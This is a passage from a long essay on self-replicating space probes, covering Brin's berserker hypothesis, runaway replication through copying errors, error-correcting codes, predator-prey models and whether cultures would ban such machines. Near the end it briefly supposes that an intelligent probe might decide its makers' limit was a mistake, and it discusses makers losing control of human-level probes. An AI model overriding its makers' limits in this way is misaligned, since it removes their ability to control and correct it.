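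The scientist and novelist David Brin brought the idea into the debate over extraterrestrial life with *The 'Great Silence'* (1983), which catalogues explanations for why we see no sign of other civilisations. He tested each against a principle he called non-exclusiveness, that behaviour will be diverse unless something forces it to be uniform. Many explanations fail because they require every species to make the same choice, such as never travelling.

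Brin's "deadly probes" explanation requires only one hostile species. He imagined many species sending out replicating probes with friendly messages, while one species in a hundred, a thousand or ten thousand was xenophobic. That species would arm its probes with bombs and program them to home in on any unfamiliar radio signal. Brin wrote that "it need only happen once" for the result to become the galaxy's normal condition, in a passage quoted in *The Berserker Hypothesis* (Felton, 2022). According to Science Frontiers, he found only this explanation and one other, an "ecological holocaust", fully consistent with both observation and non-exclusiveness.

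The more builders there are, the more likely it is that at least one is hostile. If one species in 10,000 is hostile and 10,000 species can build probes, the chance of at least one hostile builder is 63 per cent. Naudé cites an estimate of 36 communicating civilisations in the galaxy, which would lower the chance to about 0.4 per cent, or 30 per cent if one species in a hundred is hostile. More civilisations will have existed over the galaxy's history, which raises these figures. Within a single spread-out civilisation, each settlement counts as a builder, or each group within a settlement that can obtain a replicator.

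Berserkers could destroy a civilisation without consuming the galaxy. One or a few per star could watch every system and wait, which would make them harder to notice than runaway replication.

The novelist Charles Stross proposed a self-replicating probe that could attack its targets from a distance. According to The Week's *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick*, the probe would look for a system with plenty of planetary material and turn it into a vast swarm of solar-powered computers that captures all the star's light. The swarm would search nearby stars for oxygen in planetary atmospheres and for artificial radio signals. It would attack with what Stross called an N-D laser, a beam that draws on the star's entire output.

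The economist Robin Hanson argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that an arrangement in which berserkers only suppress others is unstable, because they would sometimes try switching to rapid growth. His objection is to the idea of a permanently quiet galaxy full of berserkers, and it does not make them less dangerous to a civilisation they have already reached.

Naudé offers a possible motive for releasing replicators, using a simple game in which attack looks rational. One civilisation discovers another and can reply, stay silent or strike. A successful strike is worth something to the attacker because it removes a possible future enemy, while every peaceful outcome is worth zero. Striking is therefore the best choice, but only because of the values chosen. The game includes no benefit from trade or knowledge and no chance of failure or retaliation, although Naudé acknowledges in the text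 that a strike might reveal the attacker's location.

Destroying one world of a civilisation that has many would leave survivors on the others, who would want to retaliate and might know where the attack came from. A first strike therefore makes sense only if it can reach nearly every world. Replicators might be able to do this, so they could make an otherwise foolish attack attractive.

Some attackers could achieve their goal without surviving. JordanStone thought the most likely reason for destroying a galactic civilisation was to end suffering on an enormous scale. The threat of retaliation would not deter someone who had that goal and was willing to die for it. Releasing the machines would also be hard to undo, because they could still be running after their makers changed their minds, as Saberhagen's berserkers outlasted the war they were built for.

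### Attack and defence

One hostile builder is enough to start an attack, but whether it succeeds depends on the defenders, who can build replicators too and already hold the materials and energy around their own stars. Finnveden used part of this argument against JordanStone. He read Stross's scenario as one about killing civilisations before they become technologically advanced, and thought an advanced civilisation could probably watch for hostile replicators and destroy their weapons before these became strong enough to threaten it. Another commenter, Sharmake, argued that once a civilisation had surrounded one star with energy collectors, it would be virtually invulnerable to extinction unless current physics was badly wrong.

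The value of a head start is easy to estimate. Suppose the defenders begin with R times as much industry as the attackers, and that the two sides double their industry in times T_d and T_a. If both can keep growing, the attackers catch up after

t = log₂R / (1/T_a − 1/T_d)

and if they grow no faster than the defenders, they never do. Against Freitas's 443-tonne seed factory, a settled system with 443 million tonnes of machinery, less than the steel that humanity now makes in a year, has a millionfold lead, or about 20 doublings. At Freitas's doubling time of 52 years, the attackers would need about a thousand years to catch up even if the defenders did not grow at all. If the attackers doubled every year, they would need only 20.

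So the attackers' doubling time has to be compared with the time the defenders take to notice them and respond. Attackers might grow faster because they put all their resources into copying themselves. They might also start where nobody was looking, such as among distant comets or in an empty star system nearby.

Bostrom judged that attackers have the advantage on a single planet. He thought a destructive microscopic replicator would be considerably easier to build than a global defence against one, and building it would require no rare isotopes or large plants that inspectors could find. He therefore expected a period of vulnerability between the first dangerous replicators and the first effective defences. Even after that period, he feared an arms race in which each side had a strong reason to strike first.

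Interstellar distances give the defenders more time. A probe flying at a tenth of the speed of light takes 1,000 years to cover 100 light years, while a radio warning takes 100. Settlements at that distance would have 900 years' notice if someone saw the attack begin and survived long enough to report it. If the probe flew at 99 per cent of the speed of light, they would have about a year. The probe would also have to slow down with its exhaust pointing towards the system it was about to enter, which could reveal its approach.

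Beam weapons give no warning, but they are hard to aim. Finnveden's main argument for the defence was that long-range attacks must concentrate their energy on a small area, so a target can avoid them by moving unpredictably. A tiny acceleration is enough. An attacker 100 light years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and the beam takes another century to arrive. Over those 200 years, a space habitat that accelerated steadily at one trillionth of a metre per second squared would end up about 20,000 kilometres from its expected position, more than the width of the Earth. A planet cannot easily dodge, so a civilisation that lived mostly on planets would be much more exposed.

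JordanStone remained convinced that attack would beat defence. Countries take centuries to build, and nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. JordanStone could think of no defence against a replicating probe that studied a system's defences and redesigned itself to beat them. But if attackers could build machines this clever, defenders could too, and they would have far more material to work with. JordanStone's best example of a weapon with no possible defence was vacuum decay, which does not need replicators. Finnveden put the chance that attackers have the advantage in space at below 50 per cent, though he said he was not very confident.

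Fleeing offers less protection than it seems to. Jelle Donders suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would separate at almost twice that speed, putting some of them beyond the reach of any disaster. Dan Keys corrected this, noting that two probes each leaving at 70 per cent of light speed separate at 94 per cent, as measured from either one, so a light-speed disaster could still reach them. Replicators travel slower than light, so fast enough refugees could stay ahead of them, but only if they never stopped to settle.

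If holding territory is easier than taking it, whoever arrives first has the advantage. Berserkers that had already occupied an empty system would be hard to remove, and a young civilisation in a galaxy full of them would arrive late everywhere except at home. The economist James Miller and a co-author, whom Naudé quotes, argued that colonising nearby space might therefore be prudent self-defence. Aviel Parrack, who also commented on JordanStone's essay, added that if no one can conquer a star system, no one can rescue the victims of a settlement that has turned monstrous.

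Hunting down the attackers may not eliminate them either. A predator-prey study of replicating probes found that "significant quantities of prey probes can persist throughout the Galaxy", according to a passage quoted in Fourmilab's *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2021). This is a problem both for berserkers that hunt other probes and for defenders who hope to clear the galaxy of berserkers. In ordinary predator-prey systems, predators starve when prey becomes scarce, and the prey then recovers. Hunter probes that could get their raw material from asteroids would not depend on prey, but they would still have to find the last few targets.

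To end a civilisation spread across many worlds, attackers must defeat nearly all of them. Suppose each of 1,000 worlds independently has only a 1 per cent chance of withstanding an attack. The chance that all of them fall is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. The losses would be appalling, but the civilisation would probably survive the first assault. If every world relied on the same defensive design, however, a flaw in it would expose them all, and the chance of losing everything would rise to 99 per cent.

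All of these defences depend on the defenders expanding production about as fast as the attackers. A civilisation with a large enough industry and an early enough warning might defend itself without replicators of its own. Otherwise it would have to build replicators after the attack had begun, from designs it had never tested.

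## Whether copying errors would make safe replicators dangerous

A replicator built for mining or exploration might become a berserker without anyone intending it. Its makers would give it some limit, such as an order to stop after ten copies, but a copying error might remove that limit and leave the rest of the machine working. According to Wiley, this fear was central to Sagan and Newman's case against replicating probes. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had raised it a year earlier, in a letter that *Physics Today* printed alongside Ornstein's. Benford wrote that no template can guarantee exact copies and that cosmic rays would keep altering the machines' instructions. An altered machine might even return to its makers' planet and try to destroy the biosphere.

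### What a copying error can do

Most errors would probably produce a dead copy, one that does not work or cannot reproduce. Some would produce a harmless variant, which reproduces normally despite a trivial difference. A few might produce a runaway variant, which reproduces without its original limit.

Experiments with very small programs show how harmless variants arise. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes self-copying programs only 32 bytes long. The experimenters changed a random byte, let the program copy itself, and repeated this up to eight times to see whether it could still reproduce. In one family of programs, a single instruction copies all 32 bytes, including some at the end that play no part in copying. Every descendant inherits any error in those bytes, but the error has no effect.

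Runaway variants matter even if they are very rare, because selection favours them. A machine that keeps copying leaves more descendants than one that stops, and those descendants inherit the fault, so it can spread without malice or intelligence. For example, a billion probes might finish copying and stop, while one more has lost the instruction to stop. If it and its descendants double in number every 52 years, as Freitas's factory would, they will outnumber the rest after 30 doublings, or about 1,600 years. The probes that stopped would also have left most of the local material untouched, so the runaways would have plenty to use.

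Selection can act only on a variant that already works, so the danger depends heavily on how often copying errors produce one. An error may be more likely to remove a limit than to add an ability, since only one part has to fail. Cancer often begins this way. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, notes that more than half of human cancers have lost the protection of genes such as the one for p53, a protein that stops damaged cells from dividing.

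A designer can reduce the danger of losing a replicator's limit to a copying error by making the machine unable to copy itself without it. An error that deletes the limit then produces a copy that cannot reproduce, whereas if the limit were a separate line in the program, everything else could keep running. Wiley reports that Tipler conceded the danger of mutation in 1980 and proposed this remedy, with restrictions so deeply built in that any mutant would be stillborn. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben cite a precedent from Avida, a simulated world of evolving programs, where a program cannot evolve if every possible mutation stops it from copying itself. They think engineers might make a physical replicator equally brittle. That would be harder in a machine with millions of parts, many of which can be slightly wrong and still work.

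### The risk over many copies

Let u be the chance that making one copy produces a runaway variant that no check catches, and let R be the number of copies. Each copy is safe with probability 1 − u. If errors are independent, all R copies are safe with probability (1 − u)^R, so

risk of at least one runaway = 1 − (1 − u)^R

When the risk is small, it is close to u times R. Sending one mission to every star in the galaxy would need about 10^11 copies, while Ellery and Eiben's proposal for the Moon would need only about a million.

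| Chance per copy, u | Risk with a million copies | Risk with 10^11 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 1% | practically certain |
| 10^-11 | 1 in 100,000 | 63% |
| 10^-12 | 1 in a million | 9.5% |
| 10^-13 | 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| 10^-15 | 1 in a billion | 0.01% |

To keep the total risk for the galaxy under 1 per cent, u must be below about 10^-13, or one in ten trillion. The lunar project could tolerate an error rate 100,000 times higher.

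The number of copies could also grow well past 10^11 because machines wear out. If every star's probe had to replace itself once every thousand years for a billion years, the total would reach 10^17 copies, and u would have to be below 10^-19.

The formula covers only errors that arise in copying. If the first probe is launched with a flaw in its stopping rule, every descendant inherits it, even if the copying is perfect.

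### Wiley's comparison with the human body

Wiley argued in 2011 that engineers could meet this kind of standard, and his first comparison was with computer memory. Each bit in a computer's working memory is stored as a tiny charge that leaks, so the chip has to recharge it many times a second while also correcting damage from radiation. Wiley called the worldwide rate of undetected, uncorrected errors negligible, though he gave no figure to compare with a target such as 10^-13. Memory chips are good evidence that machines can copy data accurately, but much weaker evidence that they can copy furnaces and motors accurately.

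Wiley also compared replicators with human cells, which divide about 10^16 times in a lifetime, making 100,000 times as many copies as a mission to every star would. Many people never develop a malignant tumour, even though the body's defences evolved without foresight. Wiley concluded that the whole galactic mission should carry about 1/100,000th of one person's risk of cancer, and probably much less with deliberate engineering.

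Ellery attributes about 30 per cent of deaths in developed countries to cancer, which works out at roughly one fatal cancer for every 3 × 10^16 cell divisions. If probes went wrong equally rarely, the chance of a runaway in 10^11 copies would be about one in 300,000.

That estimate depends on the number of copies, and Wiley assumed one probe per star per mission. Elsewhere in the paper, he estimated that between 100 and 100 billion probes should have reached our solar system. He assumed that between 100,000 and ten billion societies had arisen, counting colonies, that at least a tenth of them sent out probes, on one to ten missions each, and that each mission reached at least 1 per cent of the galaxy. If the numbers were similar at every star, the galaxy would have seen between 10^13 and 10^22 copies. The upper figure is a million times the number of cell divisions in a body. Wiley used the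 calculation to show how puzzling the absence of probes is. A single civilisation deciding whether to build replicators would add only its own copies to the total, but it would be exposed to copying errors in every other civilisation's probes as well.

Errors can also build up along a line of descent. Cancer usually needs several mutations in the same line of cells, and a runaway might need several faults too. If it needs k faults, each with a small chance v per copying, a line of g successive copyings collects all k with a probability of about (gv)^k. Most human cells stop after about 50 divisions, though stem cells in the gut go through thousands. Probes that hop ten light years at a time would need 10,000 successive copyings to cross the galaxy. A line that long would be 40,000 times as likely to collect two faults as a line of 50, which would use up most of Wiley's margin. Probes could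 avoid this build-up by finding and repairing errors at every copying.

Large animals offer some support for Wiley. A whale has far more cells than a mouse, but larger species do not seem to get more cancer, which biologists call Peto's paradox. Evidently defences against runaway copying can improve as the number of copies rises. But these defences evolved by trial and error, as animals with weak ones died, and a civilisation might not survive its first failure.

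The stakes differ for the same reason. Cancer kills one body and nearly always dies with its host, whereas a runaway replicator could threaten everyone and carry on afterwards. A civilisation might therefore not accept odds that would reassure a patient. If 10^11 settled star systems were at risk, a one in 300,000 chance of losing them all would mean an expected loss of more than 300,000 systems.

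Wiley also argued that an advanced probe would be at least as intelligent as a person and would notice if its offspring were dangerously abnormal. He suggested that anyone who cannot imagine the cancer scenario happening to brilliant and wise humans exploring the galaxy should dismiss it for probes as well. But it is easy to imagine human explorers drifting away from their founders' aims over 10,000 generations. An intelligent parent could catch many faults in its offspring, but only if its own judgement was sound.

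### Kowald's error catastrophe

Errors might instead disable the probes before they got far. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) takes this idea from research on ageing cells. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, including the protein parts of new ribosomes. If their accuracy is below a critical level, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Living cells normally stay above that level, where the error rate stabilises.

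A replicator's machines make its next machines, so a slightly inaccurate cutting tool makes a slightly worse one. This can happen even if the software is copied perfectly, so protecting the instructions is not enough to prevent it.

Kowald illustrated the effect with what he called a toy model. Let S be how well a probe works, starting from 1. Each generation keeps a fraction q of its parent's quality, so after n generations

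S(n) = q^n

A worse probe takes longer to reproduce, and one whose quality has fallen to S_d cannot reproduce at all. The time to build a copy is therefore

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where k sets the overall speed. Kowald chose a 5 per cent loss per generation (q = 0.95), a breakdown level of 10 per cent, and k = 425, which makes the first copying take 500 years.

| Generation | Quality remaining | Years to build the next probe |
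|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 |
| 10 | 60% | 850 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,600 |
| 30 | 21% | 3,700 |
| 40 | 13% | 15,000 |
| 44 | 10.5% | 91,000 |
| 45 | below 10% | never |

He then added 500 years of flight for each five-light-year hop, at 1 per cent of the speed of light. The probes cover their first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000, but they never reach 225 light years.

The outcome is very sensitive to q. For a line of probes to last 10,000 generations, enough to cross the galaxy in short hops, each generation could lose no more than about 0.023 per cent of its quality. That loss is about 200 times smaller than Kowald assumed, but no law of physics rules it out. Kowald accepted that engineers could build a probe that avoided the catastrophe altogether, but argued that they would have no reason to.

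He argues that intelligent beings have limited lifespans, which he guessed might reach a few thousand years without ageing. They would therefore want results soon, and would care little about a star 200 light years away that their probes could not reach for 40,000 years. Their resources are also limited, and more accurate copying requires more inspections, more rejected parts and more machinery, all of which slow down the first few generations of probes. He concludes that the best design for the builders would copy itself quickly and somewhat inaccurately, explore the nearby stars and eventually break down.

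Much of this is plausible for an ordinary space agency, but less so for a long-lived culture, which by definition plans over many thousands of years. Kowald's argument also depends on every civilisation making the same choice, a weakness Brin found in many explanations of the galaxy's silence. Kowald's curve relating accuracy to building time is only a sketch, and it does not show that the fastest design must fall below the critical accuracy.

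The model also gives every probe in a generation the same quality. In reality, some copies would be better made than others, and these would reproduce sooner and leave more offspring. Because better-made probes would also make better copies, selection would tend to slow the decline.

An error catastrophe would offer only limited protection, because a runaway replicator could ruin its makers' home system, and many others, long before its line died out. At the local stellar density Ellery uses, a sphere 225 light years in radius contains around 190,000 stars. Forty-four doublings turn one machine into nearly 18 trillion.

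### Error-correcting codes

In reply to Kowald, Ellery argues that a replicator's instructions can carry error-correcting codes, which add spare data so that it can detect and repair mistakes. Ellery also argues that precise measurement and calibration can keep hardware quality from slipping between generations.

The simplest code stores several copies of each bit and takes a majority vote. Suppose each stored bit has a one in a million chance of being wrong when the machine reads it, and the full instructions are a trillion bits long.

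| Stored copies of each bit | Chance that the vote gets a bit wrong | Chance of any error in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-6 | practically certain |
| 3 | 3 × 10^-12 | 95% |
| 5 | 10^-17 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10^-23 | 1 in 29 billion |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10^-28 | 1 in 8,000 trillion |

With nine copies, u would be far below 10^-13 even if every error produced a runaway. The storage needed grows in proportion to the number of copies, while the error rate falls exponentially. Ellery and Eiben describe codes that need much less redundancy. One that spacecraft already use adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can correct up to 16 wrong symbols anywhere in the resulting block.

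They suggest aiming for one wrong bit in 10^15, assuming a limit of a million machines. That error rate would be too high for probes spreading across the galaxy. With trillion-bit instructions, one probe in a thousand would carry an error, so 10^11 copies would include 100 million flawed ones. Keeping the total risk under 1 per cent would then require fewer than one flawed probe in ten billion to be dangerous. The voting table suggests that stronger error-correcting codes could make copying accurate enough with modest overhead.

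These calculations assume that errors strike each copy independently. A fault in the circuit that counts the votes could make all nine copies useless at once, just as a threat common to every world removes the protection of having many worlds. Ellery also found that a counter meant to limit the number of copies can fail and allow runaway growth.

Calibration can help with inaccurate tools, although codes cannot. A workshop need not make parts that are worse than its own equipment. In the nineteenth century, machinists learned to make very flat plates without a flat plate to copy, by working three rough ones against each other in turn. A probe could check its lengths against the wavelength of light, which is the same at every star. Kowald's assumption that quality must fall in every generation is therefore too pessimistic for any property that the probe can measure and correct.

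Ellery and Eiben concede, however, that codes may only slow evolution, and that copying errors would eventually appear if the population kept growing. They also warn that partial control can be worse than none because it gives an illusion of safety.

A line of replicators can evolve into something dangerous only if it copies itself accurately enough to survive but inaccurately enough to change. An experiment with self-copying AI models suggests that this range of accuracy can be narrow. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports on models that pass on their own weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. The experiment followed 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, most populations died out. Others stopped mutating, or adapted a little and then stalled.

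In one study, most mutations broke a design's ability to copy itself, so selection favoured lower and lower mutation rates until too little variation remained for further adaptation. Another design in the same study did better because it varied only its controller and left the copying machinery alone. Von Neumann's scheme allows a similar separation, since a fault in the added machine D leaves the copying parts intact. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) points out that von Neumann's automaton could pass on changes but had no source of variation, so it would not have evolved. The probes to worry about might be those that protect their copying machinery very well but let their behaviour vary.

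### Predators among the probes

In another of the 1982 letters to *Physics Today*, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj suggested that mutant probes would keep the population down by consuming other probes. A finished probe is full of refined materials, which are easier to use than rock. The Nadjs expected the instructions that let probes recognise their siblings to fail eventually, after which some machines would cannibalise the rest. They argued from thermodynamics that a perfectly reliable system of self-repair would need infinite energy. That may be true of a perfect system, but error-correcting codes show that a very low error rate needs only a finite amount of checking.

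Wiley describes a fuller version that Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand gave in 2005. In it, predators greatly slow the spread of the original probes, and a food web might develop in which machines chase each other around one part of the galaxy instead of carrying out their mission.

Wiley objected that the predators could not catch up. Probes can hardly hunt each other between stars, so attacks would happen only where they stop to reproduce. Predators must also stop to reproduce, and a new predator starts somewhere behind the expanding front, so the region its descendants occupy stays inside the region the original probes have already reached. Predators that made fewer stops could overtake the front in one direction but not in every direction. They might catch up everywhere once the front stopped at the edge of the galaxy, but by then the probes would have visited every star.

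The astronomer Duncan Forgan examined what would happen after that in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019). He used the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. With x for the number of prey probes and y for the number of predators at one star, they are

dx/dt = αx(1 − x/K) − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. Prey multiply at rate α until they approach K, the largest population the system can support, and predators eat them at a rate set by β. Predators multiply by eating prey, at a rate set by δ, and die at rate γ.

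The prey survive because, in the second equation, predators increase only while x is greater than γ/δ. When prey become scarcer than that, predators starve faster than they reproduce, and the prey recover. If K is very large, the two populations rise and fall in endless cycles. A smaller K damps the cycles until both populations settle.

With Forgan's values for a single star, the system could support 20,000 prey probes. With about 430 predators living off them, the prey fall by 95 per cent to 1,000, which is still a great many probes for one star.

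Forgan then linked 500 stars, between about 23,000 and 33,000 light years from the galactic centre, and let predator and prey probes travel between neighbours. When every star had the same conditions, the total populations settled down, though this took 200 to 400 million years if migration was very slow. When the prey's growth rate, the capacity of each system or the migration rate varied from star to star, the totals kept fluctuating. Large numbers of prey survived in every run. Ellery also expects cycles rather than extinction, with a period that depends on how quickly the two populations grow and die. His formula gives about eight million years for Forgan's single star, close to the 8.6 million in the simulation.

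Smooth equations like these understate the risk of extinction because they let a population recover after falling to a tiny fraction of one machine, when a real population would already have died out. Migration from neighbouring stars would make up for some local extinctions, but a model that counted whole probes would be more convincing.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, found a larger problem. Foxes starve without rabbits, but a predator probe could still mine asteroids, as its ancestors did. They therefore changed the equations to

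dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Here A is the rate at which predators multiply using ordinary raw materials, and B is the small rate at which mutation turns prey into predators. They left out the limit K because they assumed it was very large.

If A is greater than γ, predators keep multiplying even when they have only rock to eat. Once the predator population y passes (α − B)/β, the prey decline, and they never recover because the predators never starve. In this model, the predators wipe out the prey and take their place. In the worked example of Chen and colleagues, unmutated probes would grow at a rate of 1 and predators living on rock alone at 0.75, so the galaxy fills up almost as quickly as before. The result holds even if the mutation happened only once and B is zero.

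Cycles or a steady balance return if A is zero, meaning that the predators can eat only other probes. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely to happen by chance, but more likely if designers tied a probe's ability to gather materials to its ability to recognise its own kind. They advised against that design because it might stop the population growing exponentially. That effect could be an advantage for anyone worried about runaway replication, though the link might also make predators more likely to appear.

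Predators are therefore not a reliable natural check on replicators. They might also be more dangerous than ordinary runaways, because a probe that no longer distinguishes other probes from ore may also mistake a city, which contains a lot of refined metal, for ore.

### What nobody has measured

All of these models use invented rates, because no one has a replicator to test. Forgan's model also assumes that a system's raw materials never run out and that predators do not eat each other. He thought predators would still fail to keep the galaxy clear of probes if either assumption were changed, but he did not simulate those cases.

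Kowald's q is just as uncertain. In his article for Centauri Dreams, the metallurgist Peter Marinko said he knew of no study that had worked out the full process for turning asteroid material into finished iron parts without supplies from Earth. Even the furnace is a problem, because its heat-resistant lining has to be made in another furnace. Until engineers work out steps like these, they cannot say how much quality a probe would lose in each generation, or how much it could recover by calibration.

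Simple growth formulas also treat replicators as immortal. Freitas and Merkle think a real one would probably wear out or suffer damage after a limited number of copies. In Chen and colleagues' model, predators that wore out faster than they could reproduce from rock would no longer take over, and the prey would survive.

The biggest unknown is u, which depends on how often copying errors occur, how often checks miss them, and what share of the missed errors leave a machine that works but has lost its limit. Engineers can already measure the first two for stored data and for individual parts. The third depends on the whole design and could be anything from one in a hundred to practically zero.

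## Whether a long-lived culture would ban replicators

A culture deciding whether to build replicators would have to choose without knowing how often a copying error produces a runaway. Sagan and Newman expected any culture prudent enough to last to refuse. Their conclusion needs five premises:

1. Replicators carry a risk of catastrophe that no design can remove.
2. A culture that plans for thousands of years sees this before it builds any.
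3. It cares more about surviving than about what replicators offer.
4. It can get most of what they offer in other ways.
5. It can make a rule against them hold.

If all five are true, giving up replicators looks sensible. But they lead to a ban only if no weaker rule would reduce the danger enough, and one of the first people to publish the argument had a weaker rule in mind.

### The original statements

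Freitas and Merkle credit Michael Arbib with first suggesting self-replicating probes in the scientific literature, in 1974. Arbib imagined a sphere of such machines growing outwards from their home planet, and in the same passage asked what would happen if they started to mutate.

In a 1982 letter to *Physics Today*, Benford predicted that a society able to plan a thousand-year research programme would surely take precautions against machines that might gobble up the galaxy, either to protect its own future interests or to avoid leaving later life short of industrial materials. He left open whether it would launch any, but thought it would keep them "in the neighborhood", which he guessed meant within a few hundred parsecs of home. He thought thousands of these "spheres of self-interest" might exist in the galaxy without much overlap.

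A radius of 300 parsecs is about 1,000 light years. At the local density Ellery uses, the sphere would contain about 16 million stars. With one copy per star, a culture could keep the risk of a runaway under 1 per cent if fewer than one copy in 1.6 billion went wrong, a standard about 6,000 times looser than the one for the whole galaxy. Benford's limit reduces the number of chances for an accident but would not contain a runaway, because the machine most likely to cross the border is one that has lost its instruction to stop.

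Sagan and Newman went further in 1983. According to Centauri Dreams, their paper argued that replicating probes are too much like viruses to build, because they would endanger their makers and every species they met. Wiley calls this the "voluntary refrainment" argument. Sagan and Newman also had a reason to think that restraint could last. According to Barrow and Tipler's *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), they suggested that civilisations learn to control dangerous technology such as nuclear weapons before it destroys them, and then control replicating probes in the same way.

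That dispute was about probes, and a rule against launching them would be enough to explain why none have arrived. But runaway copying could also endanger the builders, and a runaway on a culture's own moon would be much closer to its cities than one at another star. If the risk of runaway copying justifies a rule against probes, it seems to justify one against replicators at home too. A culture that adopted this wider rule would also give up far more, since most of the early economic uses are at home.

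### Staying home because of the cost

In a letter in the same issue, Drake also predicted that nobody would send probes, but because of the cost, time and energy required rather than the danger. He objected that Tipler treated whatever was possible as inevitable. A probe that could mine and manufacture at an unknown destination would weigh at least hundreds of tonnes and cost more than the Apollo programme. At the speed Drake took Tipler to be proposing, it might achieve something in 100,000 years. To get results in about a century, it would have to fly at a tenth of the speed of light, which Drake calculated would take at least 10^22 joules, or as much energy as the United States produced in 100 years. He thought a civilisation would sooner build cities on its oceans, turn its polar regions into gardens and settle its own planetary system.

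Another correspondent, Michael Gerver of the Plasma Fusion Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, doubted that any species would be patient enough to spend $30 billion on a project with no return for 10,000 years. He could easily believe that the chance of a species doing so was below one in ten billion.

In his reply, Tipler said Drake had overestimated the cost of a fast probe by two or three orders of magnitude, because the probe would run on thermonuclear explosions and not on power from Earth's industry. Tipler himself proposed a slower probe, which would carry a payload of 1,000 tonnes at 30 kilometres a second. If fuel cost as much as petrol and made up most of the expense, the mission would cost $30 billion if launched from the Earth's surface, or $3 billion from the outer solar system. But the probe would take about 43,000 years to reach the nearest star, so the plan answers Drake's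 objection about cost while strengthening Gerver's objection about patience.

Tipler priced a fast probe that could also stop at about $100 trillion. He expected this to fall to $100 billion within 400 years, because raw materials had been getting cheaper relative to wages for two centuries. He estimated that these relative prices take between 20 and 50 years to fall to 37 per cent of their starting level. That range is too wide for a forecast, since over 400 years the slower rate brings the probe's price down to $34 billion and the faster rate to about $200,000.

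The energy requirement is a better guide. Drake's 10^22 joules is what sunlight delivers to the Earth in about 16 hours. A civilisation with large solar collectors in space could supply that much energy, so the requirement might keep a young civilisation at home but probably not an old one.

Drake's civilisations would not need a ban, because nobody in them thinks a probe is worth the price. That restraint would last only while probes stayed expensive, and it would not stop people from building replicators for use at home, where the returns could arrive within a human lifetime.

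### Whether better machines would remove the danger

Tipler never denied that a replicator could get out of control. He and Barrow offer three answers in their book. The first is Tipler's earlier proposal to build the controls so deeply into a probe that it cannot reproduce without them. Barrow and Tipler compare this with the constraints biologists place on cells used in genetic engineering. They also suggest that probes could found colonies of their makers' species at each star, and that the colonists could destroy any probe that went wrong, provided the probes were less intelligent than the colonists. The answer they consider most likely is that the makers might not mind, because an advanced probe would be an intelligent being and a civilisation that had outgrown racism would let it act as it chose.

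Those last two answers cannot apply to the same machine. Colonists can police probes only if the probes are inferior to them, but the makers would accept losing control only of probes they regarded as equals or heirs. Barrow and Tipler define a von Neumann probe as having human-level intelligence, so the colonists would have little advantage over it. The colonists would also have to notice the fault before the runaway population outgrew their industry.

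Makers who accept losing control of their machines might still worry about being killed by them. Barrow and Tipler reply that people should fear robot descendants no more than human ones. They appeal to comparative advantage, the economic theory that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. But the theory assumes that neither side simply takes what the other has. Barrow and Tipler themselves advise against attacking such robots or trying to enslave them.

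Wiley also challenges the premise, accusing Sagan and Newman of "biological bias", the often unconscious belief that a computer cannot match human intellect. In his view, their side pictures a civilisation slightly ahead of ours that recklessly adds replication to a simple probe, while Tipler's side pictures a far older civilisation that builds a brilliant machine for benevolent exploration.

Wiley is probably right about the disagreement, but this does not settle which kind of machine a culture should plan for. He expects replicators to become feasible between 200 and 500 years after a civilisation becomes technological, and an early replicator need not be very intelligent. Ellery's designs, for example, rely on printed motors and vacuum tubes. A culture would probably have to decide about simple replicators first, when building them would be reckless. Intelligence also helps only with accidents,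 because a Clever probe that might notice a fault in its offspring might equally decide that its makers' limit was a mistake.

Wiley sets aside deliberate release on the grounds that neither side of the debate had it in mind. A culture choosing its laws would have to consider it, because error correction cannot stop someone from building a berserker on purpose. So the first premise still holds, in a modest form, despite these objections. Good engineering might make accidents very rare, but some risk would remain, and nobody yet knows how much.

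### Whether a culture would see the danger in time

Human history offers some evidence that a culture would foresee the danger, since Arbib, Benford, Sagan and Newman all described it decades before anyone could build the machine. Benford expected the first trouble to come on Earth in the twenty-first century, long before any interstellar launch, and credited the physicist Freeman Dyson with pointing this out. But a culture that foresees the danger can still disagree about how large it is. Tipler and Wiley considered the same danger and thought engineers could manage it.

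If Wiley's 200 to 500 years is about right, every culture has to make its first decision about replicators while it is young, which is a problem for the argument. Even a civilisation that is now a million years old had to decide without the experience it has gained since, and before it could know that it would last.

Benford doubted that biological beings would plan that far ahead. He argued that natural selection is unlikely to produce creatures that live for thousands of years. Such creatures would overrun their biosphere if they bred often, and would probably have evolved too slowly to be intelligent yet if they bred rarely. He also saw no human precedent for a research project meant to run for many lifetimes. He aimed these arguments at Tipler's patient probe-builders, but they apply equally to a society that gives up a useful machine for the sake of people living 10,000 years later.

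Sagan and Newman suggested a possible answer to this. Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017) quotes a passage in which they imagine a species that has made itself effectively immortal, and say it would need stricter population control than mortals do. Its members would expect to suffer the long-term consequences themselves, and people used to limiting their own reproduction might readily accept limits on how their machines reproduce. This helps only if the species becomes immortal before it develops replicators.

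### How much risk the benefits would justify

Suppose that replicators would make a culture's future better by a fraction g, but carry a chance r of ending it. If the culture simply multiplies value by probability, it should build them when (1 − r)(1 + g) is more than 1, which works out as

r < g / (1 + g)

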